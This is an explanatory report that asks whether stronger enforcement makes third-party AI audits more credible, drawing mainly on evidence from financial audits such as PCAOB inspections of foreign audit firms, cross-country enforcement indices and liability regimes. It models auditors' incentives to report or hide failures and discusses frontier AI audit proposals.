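# Does stronger enforcement make third-party AI audits more credible? Evidence across jurisdictions

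## What makes an audit credible, and what counts as enforcement

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines an organisation or a system against stated criteria and reports its conclusion. Accountants have long examined the books of listed companies in this way, and outside auditors also check factories, polluting plants, medical devices and ships. Governments have begun to require or license outside audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that develop them, and they differ widely in how strictly they enforce those rules. It is not settled whether readers can use the strength of enforcement to judge which audits to believe, and AI audits are so new that much of the evidence has to come from older kinds of audit.

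### What an AI audit examines, and for whom

The auditee is the organisation whose system, accounts or conduct an auditor examines. In AI, the auditor may examine a model, which is the trained network alone; a deployed system, which is the model together with the filters, tools and settings that users encounter; or the company's controls, such as who can approve a release and how staff guard the model's files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and warns against confusing these three subjects. A clean result for one model is little evidence about a company that runs other models internally, and it does not show that the version on sale has the same settings as the version the auditor tested.

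Most of the people who rely on such an audit had no part in it. They are business customers, government buyers, investors, insurers and regulators who want to know whether the promised safeguards exist and work. They cannot check because developers keep the relevant details confidential, often with good reason. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and nearly all worked under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. The proposal includes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which would at least let readers see how much an auditor had taken on trust. Developers also keep changing their systems, so a conclusion that was correct when the auditor reached it can be out of date within weeks.

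A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, apply the term to company audits. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, argue that auditors cannot solve this problem by publishing the details of their work, because a reader who did not watch the work has no reason to believe the auditor's description of it. Readers therefore rely on the auditor's reputation. This argument is slightly too strong for AI audits, because a second auditor with the same access can sometimes rerun a test, but few readers of an audit report have that access.

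### Quality and credibility

*Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) identifies two definitions of audit quality as the most cited. The older one, from DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), is more useful for AI. It defines quality as the probability that the auditor will both find a problem in the client's books and report it.

Audit quality depends on both finding problems and reporting them. An auditor who finds 80% of serious problems and reports them all has a quality of 0.8. One who finds 80% but reports only a quarter of those has a quality of 0.2. So does one who reports everything but finds only 20% because of poor access. Sanctions mainly affect whether auditors report what they find. They may also push auditors to look harder, but they cannot make up for a lack of skill or for access the auditee has refused.

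DeAngelo actually wrote of the probability as the market assesses it, which combines what auditors do with what people think they do. Because readers may doubt a good auditor or trust a careless one, this report uses "audit quality" for the real probability and "credibility" for how far informed readers believe the audit's conclusion.

Audit credibility and enforcement are both hard to measure. For company audits, the usual source on quality is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its chair described a deficiency rate of 46% in inspected audits as "unacceptably high". Yet Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found the opinions themselves to be extraordinarily accurate, with material misstatements uncommon and becoming more so. Both findings can be true because the most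 serious kind of deficiency in the PCAOB's reports means that the auditor signed without enough evidence, and an auditor who does that will still usually be right if most accounts are sound. Similarly, an auditor could correctly pass a safe AI system without examining it, so a correct pass is not evidence that the auditor examined the system.

Credibility has to be measured differently, and Gipper and colleagues used share prices. If investors trust reported earnings more, an earnings surprise of a given size should move the share price further. Their difference-in-differences design compared the change in this response at companies whose auditors had come under PCAOB inspection with the change at similar companies whose auditors had not yet come under it. The price response rose by almost 20%. This is decent evidence that public inspection can increase investors' trust in reported earnings,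 but it is not direct evidence that the audits got better, since the method assumes that investors judge such changes reasonably well.

### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious failure. The auditee would prefer a pass, and can hire somebody else next year. Let F be the future fees that the auditor puts at risk by reporting the failure, p the chance that a cover-up comes to light, S the official sanction that would follow, and D the damages plus the lost reputation. A self-interested auditor reports the failure when

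p × (S + D) > F

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $5 million and S + D is $20 million. If the chance of exposure, p, is 5%, hiding the failure costs the auditor $1 million on average and protects $5 million, so hiding is profitable. The break-even point is 25%, and at 30% the expected cost is $6 million. Cutting F below $1 million would also make hiding unprofitable, even with p at 5%. A government could do this by, for instance, taking the choice of auditor away from the auditee.

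DeAngelo's theory, as Simunic and Stein set it out, explains where F and D come from. Auditors bid low to win a new client and earn the money back in later years, so they lose those later profits if the client leaves. F is therefore the lost profit, not the whole fee. The profits from an auditor's other clients act as a bond against cheating, because an auditor who gets caught may lose them too, so large audit firms should be more honest. Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience, as the theory requires, and the link between the size of the bond and the ability to find a problem was vague.

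Some evidence suggests that reputation can outweigh a large fee. *Does Size Matter?*, a 2000 study of how auditors treat their bigger clients, found that among companies that might be in distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a larger client might not survive than to give a smaller client the same warning. If fees simply bought leniency, larger clients should have been less likely to receive a warning.

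A heavier sanction can substitute for more inspection, as the formula implies, only if inspectors don't respond by inspecting less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a paper on training AI models to check one another, draws on the theory of inspection games, where one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether a check is worth its cost. In equilibrium, the inspector checks just often enough that cheating breaks even. With the figures above, that means a 25% chance of exposure, but if S + D doubles to $40 million, 12.5% is enough. The expected cost of hiding stays at $5 million, and auditors hide failures as often as before. Theorists call this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments, higher punishment did reduce inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts, so bigger fines probably do some good. A fixed inspection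 timetable avoids this problem. US law requires the PCAOB to inspect audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years, whatever the penalties are.

### What a pass should do to a reader's belief

A second illustration connects the auditor's incentives to the reader. Say that a reader thinks a system is 70% likely to be safe, and that safe systems pass the audit 95% of the time. How much a pass is worth then depends on how often *unsafe* systems pass. If they pass 20% of the time, the reader's belief after a pass should be

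(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 92%

If unsafe systems pass 80% of the time, the same calculation puts the reader's belief that the system is safe at about 73% after a pass, barely above where it started. The two pass rates match the two auditors described earlier, who find equally many problems, though one reports all of them and the other reports a quarter. Their certificates may look identical. A fail from either auditor is informative, lowering the reader's belief that the system is safe to about 13% with the strict auditor and 37% with the lax one.

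The harm comes when readers mistake a lax auditor for a strict one and are 92% confident when they should be 73% confident. Simunic and Stein give a similar example. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a set of accounts contains a material error, and relies on an auditor known for catching 99% of such errors. After a clean opinion, the reader puts the remaining risk at 1%. If the auditor's work on this occasion would catch only 90% of such errors, the actual risk is 9%, but the reader cannot tell this from the opinion.

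### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Auditor independence is freedom from ties of money, employment or control that would bend the auditor's conclusion. Professional codes mostly treat it as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade it instead, and their scale for control of the auditor is a convenient one:

| Grade | Who carries out the audit | Who appoints and pays |
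|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators, or the system itself | The auditee |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | The auditee |
| 2 | A separate organisation | The auditee |
| 3 | A separate organisation with enforceable rights of access | A third party, such as a regulator or an insurer |

Ghanem and Al-Bander place most third-party audits of algorithms at grade 2. In their numerical model, an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90%, and an independently appointed firm reports all of them. They chose these figures rather than measuring them, so the ordering is more reliable than the size of the gaps. They also grade whether the auditor depends on the same AI components as the auditee and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the grade for the whole audit. An audit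 therefore gets a zero if the auditor tests the system with the auditee's own model and uses logs that the auditee could have altered, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

For AI auditors, F includes access as well as money. An evaluator who upsets a developer may lose access to its next model, and without access it cannot do the job. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that making the fee independent of the result is not enough. They list other ways to fund audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

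### Enforcement against the auditee, the auditor, or both

Enforcement strength is how likely rule-breakers are to be caught and how severe the consequences are for those caught. The rules may bind the auditee or the auditor, and this difference matters a good deal.

A regulator can fine an auditee for skipping the audit, misleading the auditor or ignoring the findings. These fines may make systems safer, which gives readers more confidence in a system before they see its audit, and may improve the auditor's access. But they do nothing directly to keep the auditor honest and could make matters worse, because the more an auditee stands to lose from a failed audit, the more it gains from a lenient auditor. Simunic and Stein also point out that managers who want an audit opinion only because the law requires one will pick the cheapest supplier. A mandate backed by fines, with no check on auditors,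 seems likely to encourage this.

Under public oversight of auditors, a public body inspects, licenses and disciplines them, which raises p and S in the formula. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

Private lawsuits work through auditor liability (D), the auditor's exposure to damages for a faulty audit. Their force depends on who can sue and whether the auditor could pay. AI auditors typically have far less capital than the developers they examine, and Brundage and colleagues worry that they would turn down the riskiest systems, where outside review is most useful. An auditee might also sue over an honest but damaging report. If that risk adds $2 million to the cost of reporting in the first illustration, hiding the problem pays again even at a 30% chance of exposure, because the expected loss from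 hiding is $6 million and the cost of reporting is $7 million. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for auditors who follow established practice, with conditions to ensure that someone remains accountable for the harm.

### Rules on paper and enforcement in practice

In research on securities law, findings about enforcement have depended on how it was measured. In 2006 La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer compared countries and concluded that private liability rules helped capital markets develop, while public enforcement made almost no difference. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) traces the debate that followed. The early work measured public enforcement by regulators' formal powers. When Jackson and Roe used staffing and budgets instead, in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009), the results on both public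 enforcement and liability standards reversed.

Later studies mostly support the emphasis on practice. Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, followed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from shortly after the Second World War to 2010 and found that companies complied better when its resources grew. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2014), in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, studied countries that were harmonising their rules. Shares became easier to trade, but more so where governments implemented the rules strictly and already had a tradition of stringent regulation, which widened the differences between the countries. Neither study is specifically about audits, and the SEC's budget measures its resources rather than the penalties it imposed. Still, comparing AI audit laws by their text alone could easily produce the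 wrong ranking.

Enforcement can also change without a change in the statute. Congress dropped a proposal to abolish the PCAOB, but the SEC replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. In August 2026 the PCAOB reported that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) they examined in 2025, down from 26% in both 2022 and 2023 and 20% in 2024. The earlier trend pointed to 14% or 17%. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) estimates the odds of so large a drop by chance at about 1 in 14,000 and suggests that softer inspection is a more likely explanation than better auditing. Outsiders cannot determine which explanation is right because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. The deficiency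 rate is a natural measure of audit quality, but it is hard to use for testing whether enforcement works because it falls both when auditors improve and when inspectors become less strict.

### Three possible answers

Enforcement may predict credibility everywhere. If so, audits under regimes with strong enforcement should be more reliable, and informed readers should trust them more, regardless of who pays the auditor. Alternatively, enforcement may predict credibility only when other conditions are also present, such as an auditor the auditee did not choose, real access, published results and someone with a right to sue.

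It is also possible that those conditions can replace enforcement. Arruñada (2000) leans toward this view in *Audit Quality*. In that account, the main safeguard is private. An auditor earns fees from enough clients that lying to keep any one of them isn't worthwhile, and public rules support this market mechanism. That safeguard is hard to rely on in frontier AI because there are so few developers to audit. Rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and a specialist AI auditor may find it hard to stay below either threshold.

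## Company audits compared across countries

Most countries require listed companies to have their accounts audited, but regulators and courts enforce the requirement much more strictly in some than in others. Researchers who compare countries mostly find more reliable accounts where enforcement is stricter. But in the study most directly about auditors, this held only for clients of the largest audit firms. Strict countries also differ from lax ones in so many other ways that it is hard to tell whether enforcement is the cause.

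### Measuring enforcement

Older studies usually measured enforcement with general scores for a country's legal system, such as ratings of the rule of law. These scores can mislead because a country can have excellent courts but employ almost nobody to check company accounts. Brown, Preiato and Tarca built two narrower indices in *Measuring Country Differences in Enforcement of Accounting Standards* (2014). AUDIT measures the environment in which public companies' auditors work, and ENFORCE measures how actively independent bodies enforce accounting standards. The indices cover 51 countries in 2002, 2005 and 2008, using public data from the International Federation of Accountants, the World Bank and national securities regulators. AUDIT roughly corresponds to enforcement against the auditor, and ENFORCE to enforcement against the company being audited.

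In preliminary tests, the indices helped explain differences between countries in market activity, financial transparency and earnings management (the use of accounting discretion to make profits look better), beyond what the general legal scores explained. Preiato, Brown and Tarca (2015) ran a much larger test in *A Comparison of Between-Country Measures of Legal Setting and Enforcement*. If accounts are reliable, stock analysts should forecast profits more accurately and disagree less. In 357,034 monthly observations on 10,769 companies in 39 countries, higher scores went with smaller forecast errors and less disagreement, even after allowing for the rule of law. They concluded that earlier research had probably understated the value of enforcement because its measures of enforcement were so noisy.

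But a later study, *European Financial Reporting Enforcement* (Johansen, Olsen and Plenborg, 2020), surveyed enforcement bodies and regulatory specialists in 17 European countries and found wide variation in practice that the indices in the accounting literature did not appear to capture. An earlier version, *Survey of European Financial Reporting Enforcement*, turned the survey answers into a new index and found that the existing ones did not generally correlate with it. European countries resemble one another more than countries worldwide do, so an index could separate strict from lax countries globally and still rank Denmark and Belgium wrongly. But many comparisons of AI audit laws will also be between similar places, such as EU members or US states, where these indices seem least reliable.

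### The same audit brand in different countries

In *The Joint Effect of Investor Protection and Big 4 Audits*, Francis and Wang (2008) asked whether strict laws improve companies' accounts regardless of who audits them. They compared clients of the Big Four with clients of smaller auditors in 42 countries between 1994 and 2004. The Big Four group included the firms' predecessors and Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002. They measured each country's investor protection in five ways: whether it has a common-law tradition, how well it protects minority shareholders, what companies must disclose, how easily investors can recover damages, and what powers the public regulator has.

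Francis and Wang could not directly observe the quality of tens of thousands of audits, so they judged it by three features of the audited accounts. The first was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as unpaid invoices, and managers have some discretion over them. Francis and Wang predicted each company's accruals from its previous year. For example, if a company had $100 of sales and $15 of current accruals one year, and its sales grew to $120 the next, they would predict $18 of current accruals. Anything above the prediction might be an attempt to inflate profit.

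| Test | What counted as higher quality | Company-years | Investor-protection scores that still mattered for Big Four clients without US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Lower accruals than the company's past would predict | 57,966 | 4 of 5 |
| Reported losses | A higher chance of reporting a loss | 85,193 | 2 of 5 |
| Timely bad news | Profits that reflect bad news sooner than good news | 68,167 | 4 of 5 |

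Francis and Wang found that earnings quality rose with investor protection among clients of Big Four auditors. Among clients of smaller auditors, none of the five investor-protection scores made a detectable difference to accruals or reported losses. In common-law countries, a typical Big Four client had a 14.4% chance of reporting a loss, compared with 10.3% for a typical client of a smaller auditor, and the gap in accruals between the two groups equalled about 10.5% of the median company's pre-tax profit. Where investor protection was extremely weak, the study found no consistent difference between the groups.

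This is what one would expect if a self-interested auditor reports a problem only when the chance of exposure times its total cost, p × (S + D), exceeds the future profit that reporting puts at risk, F. Suppose that profit is $1 million, and that exposure of a cover-up would cost a large firm $20 million and a small one $3 million. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected costs of hiding the problem are $400,000 and $60,000, so both firms hide it. At 20%, the large firm expects to lose $4 million and reports the problem, while the small firm expects to lose $600,000 and still hides it. Enforcement and reputation multiply each other's effect, so neither matters much when the other is close to zero. This is discouraging for AI, where many auditors are small specialists, because a regulator can threaten a small firm with nothing worse than closure.

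The result also casts doubt on whether a global brand guarantees a uniform audit. The Big Four have reasons to want uniformity and share training and methods across borders, but each is a federation of national partnerships under a common name. KPMG alone had registered 40 separate partnerships with the PCAOB. A partner who signs an opinion in Jakarta could lose an Indonesian client and faces mostly Indonesian courts and regulators. Francis and Wang were therefore skeptical that uniform auditing standards would do much to equalize quality unless countries also changed auditors' incentives. The litigation that US auditors had long called excessive does not appear to explain the whole pattern, which mostly held without the US companies, although the evidence on reported losses became much weaker.

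### What investors believe where the law is weak

Audits seem to add more credibility where investors have weaker legal protection. When a company first sells shares to the public, uncertain investors demand a discount, which a trusted auditor should reduce. *The Role of Big 4 Auditors in the Global Primary Market* compares these offerings across countries and finds that hiring a Big Four auditor made a significant difference to the discount only where investor protection was weak. *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure* reports a similar pattern in 30 countries outside the United States. Companies that chose a Big Four auditor or paid higher audit fees published more profit forecasts, and share prices reacted more to those forecasts. The link between auditing and forecasts was weaker where investors had more legal protection.

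This makes sense if investors use the auditor's name as a substitute for legal protection. But it fits poorly with Francis and Wang's findings, because the brand appears to earn the most trust in the countries where they found the least evidence that its audits were better. The studies differ in their samples and methods, and companies that hire expensive auditors may already be more honest, so investors could be right to trust them even if the audit added little. Still, this is a plausible case of an audit's credibility not matching its quality, and a trusted name could have the same effect in AI auditing.

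Other safeguards may substitute for enforcement. *The Influence of Country- and Firm-Level Governance on Financial Reporting Quality*, which covers a large sample of European companies, found that strong monitoring by a company's own board appeared to improve reporting in countries with weak enforcement. This supports the view that enforcement is one of several ways to make accounts reliable. However, the board is part of the company being audited, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its monitoring is strong.

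### Liability, fees and effort

Auditors who fear lawsuits can be expected to work harder, charge more, or both. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2008) modeled this in *Audit pricing, legal liability regimes, and Big 4 premiums* and tested the model on companies in 15 countries. Audit fees rose with the strictness of the liability regime. The Big Four charged more than other auditors everywhere, but their premium was smaller in countries with strict regimes. The effects were stronger for small clients.

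Higher fees alone are weak evidence of better audits, since auditors might be charging for the damages they expect to pay. Choi and colleagues therefore also examined confidential data on the hours auditors worked in four countries, and the pattern fitted the model. Four countries is a very small sample, but hours measure effort directly. Their later model, in *Cross-Listing Audit Fee Premiums* (2009), predicts that auditors also charge more when a client lists its shares in a second country with a stricter legal regime.

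The shrinking premium seems to contradict Francis and Wang. If fees track quality, smaller auditors catch up with the Big Four as the law gets stricter, but evidence from company accounts suggests they fall further behind. Francis and Wang acknowledged the conflict and suggested that effort and judgment may not improve together. Liability might push a small firm to spend more hours looking for problems without making it more willing to confront an important client. Nobody has shown that this explanation is correct, but it would allow both results to be right.

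Liability can also make auditors too cautious. Investors are most likely to sue over overstated profits, so an auditor who fears lawsuits has reason to push every client's reported profit down. This would count as higher quality on all three of Francis and Wang's measures, whether or not the lower figures were more accurate.

Such caution mainly makes a failed audit less informative. In the earlier illustration, a system that passed the strict auditor's review was 92% likely to be safe, and one that failed was 13% likely to be safe. If fear of lawsuits made the auditor fail 30% of safe systems instead of 5%, a system that passed would still be about 89% likely to be safe. But one that failed would be 47% likely to be safe, so readers would have good reason to dismiss many of the failures.

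Auditors can also protect themselves by refusing clients, which would distort comparisons between countries. Francis and Wang found some evidence that clients of smaller auditors were slower to recognize bad news in countries with stricter disclosure rules and public enforcement, but had no explanation for it. Perhaps the Big Four turn away companies with aggressive accounting in those countries, and smaller auditors take them on. Big Four clients would then look better even if no audit had improved. This is only a guess, and if the Big Four were mainly dropping companies in financial trouble, their remaining clients should have reported fewer losses in those countries, but they reported more.

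### Lawsuits or regulators

Economists disagree about whether private lawsuits or public regulators matter more. La Porta and co-authors favored private liability rules, while Jackson and Roe's data on regulators' resources supported public enforcement. Francis and Wang used La Porta's scores, which run from 0 to 1. The liability score reflects how easily investors can recover losses from companies, directors, investment banks and auditors after a misleading share offering. The public enforcement score covers the regulator's characteristics, its powers to make rules and investigate, and the sanctions available.

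Some of the scores are hard to believe as descriptions of practice. The Philippines scores 0.83 for public enforcement and the maximum of 1 for liability, while Germany scores 0.22 and 0. These scores probably reflect the text of securities laws more than what would happen to a negligent auditor in either country.

Even so, both scores predicted more conservative accounts among Big Four clients relative to other companies. The estimated effect of public enforcement was larger in all three tests and about twice as large for timely bad news (0.254 against 0.120). That is weak grounds for preferring regulators to courts, because Francis and Wang tested one score at a time and countries that score high on one tend to score high on the other. A full step may also not be comparable across the two scales. When they looked at Big Four clients alone, public enforcement no longer had a statistically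 significant link to accruals. The most one can say is that the evidence on audits gives little support to the claim that public enforcement is useless, even when researchers measure it by formal powers.

### New accounting rules or new enforcement

Comparing countries at one point in time does not show whether enforcement causes better accounts. A change in the rules offers a better test, and the largest came when many countries made International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) compulsory, starting in 2005 in the European Union. Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008) studied 26 countries in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* and found that shares became easier to trade, on average, around the switch. They warned against crediting the new standards for this because many countries were tightening enforcement at the same time.

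Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to separate the effects of adopting International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) from those of changes in enforcement. They asked regulators, accounting specialists at PricewaterhouseCoopers and academics whether and when 56 countries had substantially changed their enforcement of financial reporting between 2001 and 2009. They then tracked trading costs each quarter. In Europe, the liquidity gains were limited to Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which had all strengthened enforcement around the time they switched to IFRS. Liquidity in those countries improved by 18% to 23%, saving between $110,000 and $290,000 a year in trading costs for the median company.

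Three further comparisons make it hard to give the standards most of the credit:

- Countries with strong legal systems that adopted IFRS but did not change enforcement showed little or no gain.
- Some companies had adopted IFRS voluntarily before the switch, so their accounting rules hardly changed. Their shares became easier to trade only in the countries that changed enforcement.
- Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey strengthened enforcement after adopting IFRS, and Japan did so in 2005 without adopting it. Liquidity improved around those enforcement changes too.

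Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, interpreted the same evidence differently. They thought that both changes were necessary and that combining them produced the largest gains. Japan is hard to reconcile with this interpretation, though its reforms differed from Europe's. Christensen and colleagues also accepted that enforcement might work only with good standards. This possibility matters for AI audits because strict enforcement of a vague standard may achieve very little.

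The study is good evidence that something in the enforcement package made company accounts more useful to investors. Its more basic limitation is that it does not show how much of the improvement came from better audits. The reforms included new supervisory agencies and proactive reviews of accounts, which put pressure mainly on the companies being audited. Christensen and colleagues noted that other reforms at the time, such as changes in audit regulation, could have contributed.

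### How much the comparisons can prove

The data sets contain tens of thousands of company-years, but the strength of the evidence for a claim about countries depends on how many countries they cover. Francis and Wang rightly adjusted their statistics for this by treating all the companies in a country as a single cluster. That leaves 42 clusters, far fewer than the number of ways in which countries differ. In *On the relation between financial reporting quality and country attributes*, Isidro, Nanda and Wysocki (2020) examined 72 attributes that might explain differences in reporting quality. Four underlying factors accounted for most of what the 72 could explain, so a good enforcement score may largely reflect other traits that strict countries share.

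Studying changes over time may not fully separate a reform's effect from those of other changes made around the same time. Isidro and colleagues also found that 21 country attributes were unusually likely to change together around the adoption of IFRS, and that the apparent effect of the new standards on reporting quality disappeared once they controlled for the other changes. This problem is less serious for the enforcement reforms, because they came at different times in different countries and Christensen and colleagues controlled for other shocks within each country. But a government that reforms enforcement may well reform auditing in the same year.

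In *Accounting Enforcement's Determinants*, Kleinman, Lin and Bloch (2018) found that the Brown, Preiato and Tarca enforcement scores were strongly associated with culture, religion and political division across 42 nations. Any of these might also affect how honestly managers report or how readily auditors stand up to clients. If so, a country that copied another's audit law might gain much less from it than the correlation suggests.

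The outcome measures are also weak. Rajgopal and colleagues did their study because there was little evidence that the usual proxies for audit quality, such as fees and later corrections to the accounts, measure it. For example, a company that honestly gives its customers longer to pay can have abnormal accruals that make it look as if it is inflating its profit. Using several measures helps somewhat, but pessimistic accounts score better on all three of Francis and Wang's measures, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

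Country scores also go out of date. A German score from 2002 would have missed the reforms that Christensen and colleagues recorded a few years later, and the latest Brown, Preiato and Tarca scores are for 2008. Even a current score would be of little use in judging a particular audit. The United States had the top score on all five of Francis and Wang's measures, yet PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 29% of the audits they reviewed in 2020 and about 40% in 2022. A national score based on the text of securities law would not have shown that increase.

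Despite these problems, the correlation deserves some weight. It appears in analysts' forecasts, company accounts and trading costs, which have different weaknesses, and auditors' incentives give a good reason to expect it. It is reasonable to start with somewhat more confidence in an audit from a strictly enforced regime, particularly if the auditor has a lot to lose. Working out how much of the correlation is due to enforcement itself requires studies in which the rules change for some auditors but not others in the same country, as they did when American inspectors began to examine foreign audit firms.

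## American inspections of foreign audit firms

Since 2005, American inspectors have examined foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The law makes no exception for any country, but for years several governments refused to let the inspectors in. Researchers could therefore compare auditors whose work could be inspected with auditors whose work could not, though all worked under the same US rules. These comparisons are the closest thing to an experiment on public oversight of auditors, and the results mostly favor inspection.

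### What an inspection involves

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after a run of accounting scandals. Until then, US audit firms had reviewed one another under a scheme the profession paid for, and even the largest firms were reviewed only once every three years. Listed companies provide most of the PCAOB's funding, and the SEC oversees it. Abroad, the PCAOB inspects firms alone or jointly with the home regulator. Its *Inspections of Non-U.S. Firms* notes that the board may rely partly on that regulator's work.

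*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) describes how the PCAOB inspects an audit firm. The PCAOB tells the firm when it is coming and asks for a list of its audits of US-registered companies. Inspectors choose some of these audits, favoring the riskier ones, then read the working papers and question the auditors. They check whether the auditors followed the required procedures, how they handled departures from accounting rules, and whether they were independent of the client. They also examine firm-wide practices, including how the firm pays and promotes partners, which clients it accepts and how it monitors its own audits.

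If inspectors find a problem, the firm can respond before the inspectors write their report. The firm must fix serious failures, which can mean doing more work on an audit it has already signed. The PCAOB publishes these failures without naming the client. It keeps its criticisms of firm-wide controls secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. Firms that break the rules can face fines or lose the right to audit US-registered companies. The PCAOB fined PwC's Indian firm $1.5 million over its work for Satyam Computer Services. *All International Updates* records a $25 million fine for KPMG Netherlands in 2024, the largest the PCAOB had imposed.

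Nearly all the foreign firms in the program have few US-registered clients, so inspectors come only once every three years. If a firm has ten such clients and inspectors review two of the audits at each visit, the chance that they will review a given audit in a given year is about 7%. That raises the risk of exposure somewhat, but probably not enough to deter an auditor with a lot of future fees at stake. If inspections have large effects, changes in how the firm operates may explain more of them than deterrence does.

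### The governments that refused

By the end of 2009, the PCAOB had failed to carry out required first inspections of 49 foreign firms in 24 jurisdictions, according to an official notice on Justia (2010). The main obstacles were conflicts with local law and the need to coordinate with local authorities. The Accountant reported that the European Commission, China and Switzerland had refused entry, and that the PCAOB had published a list of more than 400 US-listed companies whose auditors it could not inspect. Share prices reacted negatively when the PCAOB disclosed its difficulties in these places, according to a 2011 study by Carcello and co-authors that Shroff cites.

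The refusals are useful to researchers because governments made the decision, often for reasons such as state secrecy and data protection. If auditors had been able to volunteer for inspection, the better ones might have done so, and their better work would have been little evidence that inspections improve audits. But the governments that refused were not a random sample, and China differs from Canada in many ways that could affect audits. Researchers therefore need to know whether the auditors already differed before inspections began.

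Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. He found no observable difference between the two groups before the inspection program. After it began, the auditors subject to inspection gave more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company might not survive the coming year. They also reported more material weaknesses, which are flaws in a company's controls that could let a serious error into the accounts, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing earnings. These effects appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

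Because there was no earlier gap, this is much better evidence than a comparison of countries at one point in time. However, a government could still have changed something else when it let inspectors in, and inspected auditors may have become more cautious rather than more accurate.

Evidence on restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, helps with the second problem. *Foreign Operations and Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations* (Chang, Fan and Hong, 2020) examines American companies with foreign subsidiaries. A US firm signs each company's audit but relies on foreign auditors for much of the work abroad. In 9,352 company-years between 2006 and 2014, companies were more likely to restate their accounts later if more of the foreign countries they operated in barred PCAOB inspections. Moving from the bottom quarter of companies to the top quarter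 on this measure was associated with an increase of 0.92 percentage points in the chance of a restatement, which averaged roughly 11%.

The effect is small, and because companies choose where to operate, the countries may not be its cause. But with less inspection, fewer errors should come to light, which would tend to hide the effect. Chang and colleagues found the worst results in countries that barred the PCAOB and also lacked strong oversight of their own.

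### Clients outside American rules

When PCAOB inspectors examine a foreign audit firm, they can select only its audits of clients listed in the US. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied such firms' other clients in 55 countries and found that audit quality improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of knowing that inspectors might come. Shroff describes an earlier version of the study, in which these clients had lower discretionary accruals and were less likely to report a very small profit, which is often a sign that a company has adjusted its accounts to avoid reporting a loss.

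This is probably because inspections change the whole firm. Fear of exposure on a particular audit cannot explain it, since the inspectors had no power to review these audits. PCAOB staff told Shroff that, at several firms, a partner's pay had not depended on whether clients later had to correct their accounts, and that inspectors typically recommended that it should. A partner who could lose pay over a correction has a reason to resist every client, including those in Tokyo. Firms also often sent technical bulletins to all their staff after an inspection.

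This result makes it harder to judge an audit by the country where it takes place, because the enforcement score of the client's home country does not reflect a foreign agency's inspections of the auditor. An AI counterpart to the PCAOB might likewise improve audits outside its own territory, provided that auditors used the same staff, pay and methods everywhere.

*PCAOB international inspections* (Hong, Kerr and Wiggins, 2022) analyzes 760 inspection reports on 305 foreign firms. Inspectors found deficiencies in a significantly smaller share of audits in the fourth and fifth rounds of inspection than in the third. Firms had also hired more staff while taking on fewer clients as the lead auditor, and the firms that expanded tended to have fewer deficiencies in the audits they led.

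But the rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are, as do the recent American figures. Local affiliates of the Big Four had a lower rate in the first round than in any later one, and their inspections became longer over the first four rounds. Hong and colleagues think the PCAOB began to examine these affiliates more closely.

### Better accounts first, more trust later

The PCAOB can take years to publish its report on a foreign firm. The firm comments on a draft, technical and legal staff review it, and the PCAOB has given priority to reports on American firms. In Shroff's 2015 sample, the average delay was 863 days. During that time, the auditor had been inspected but investors could not read the findings. This lets researchers separate the effect of better accounts from the effect of greater trust in them.

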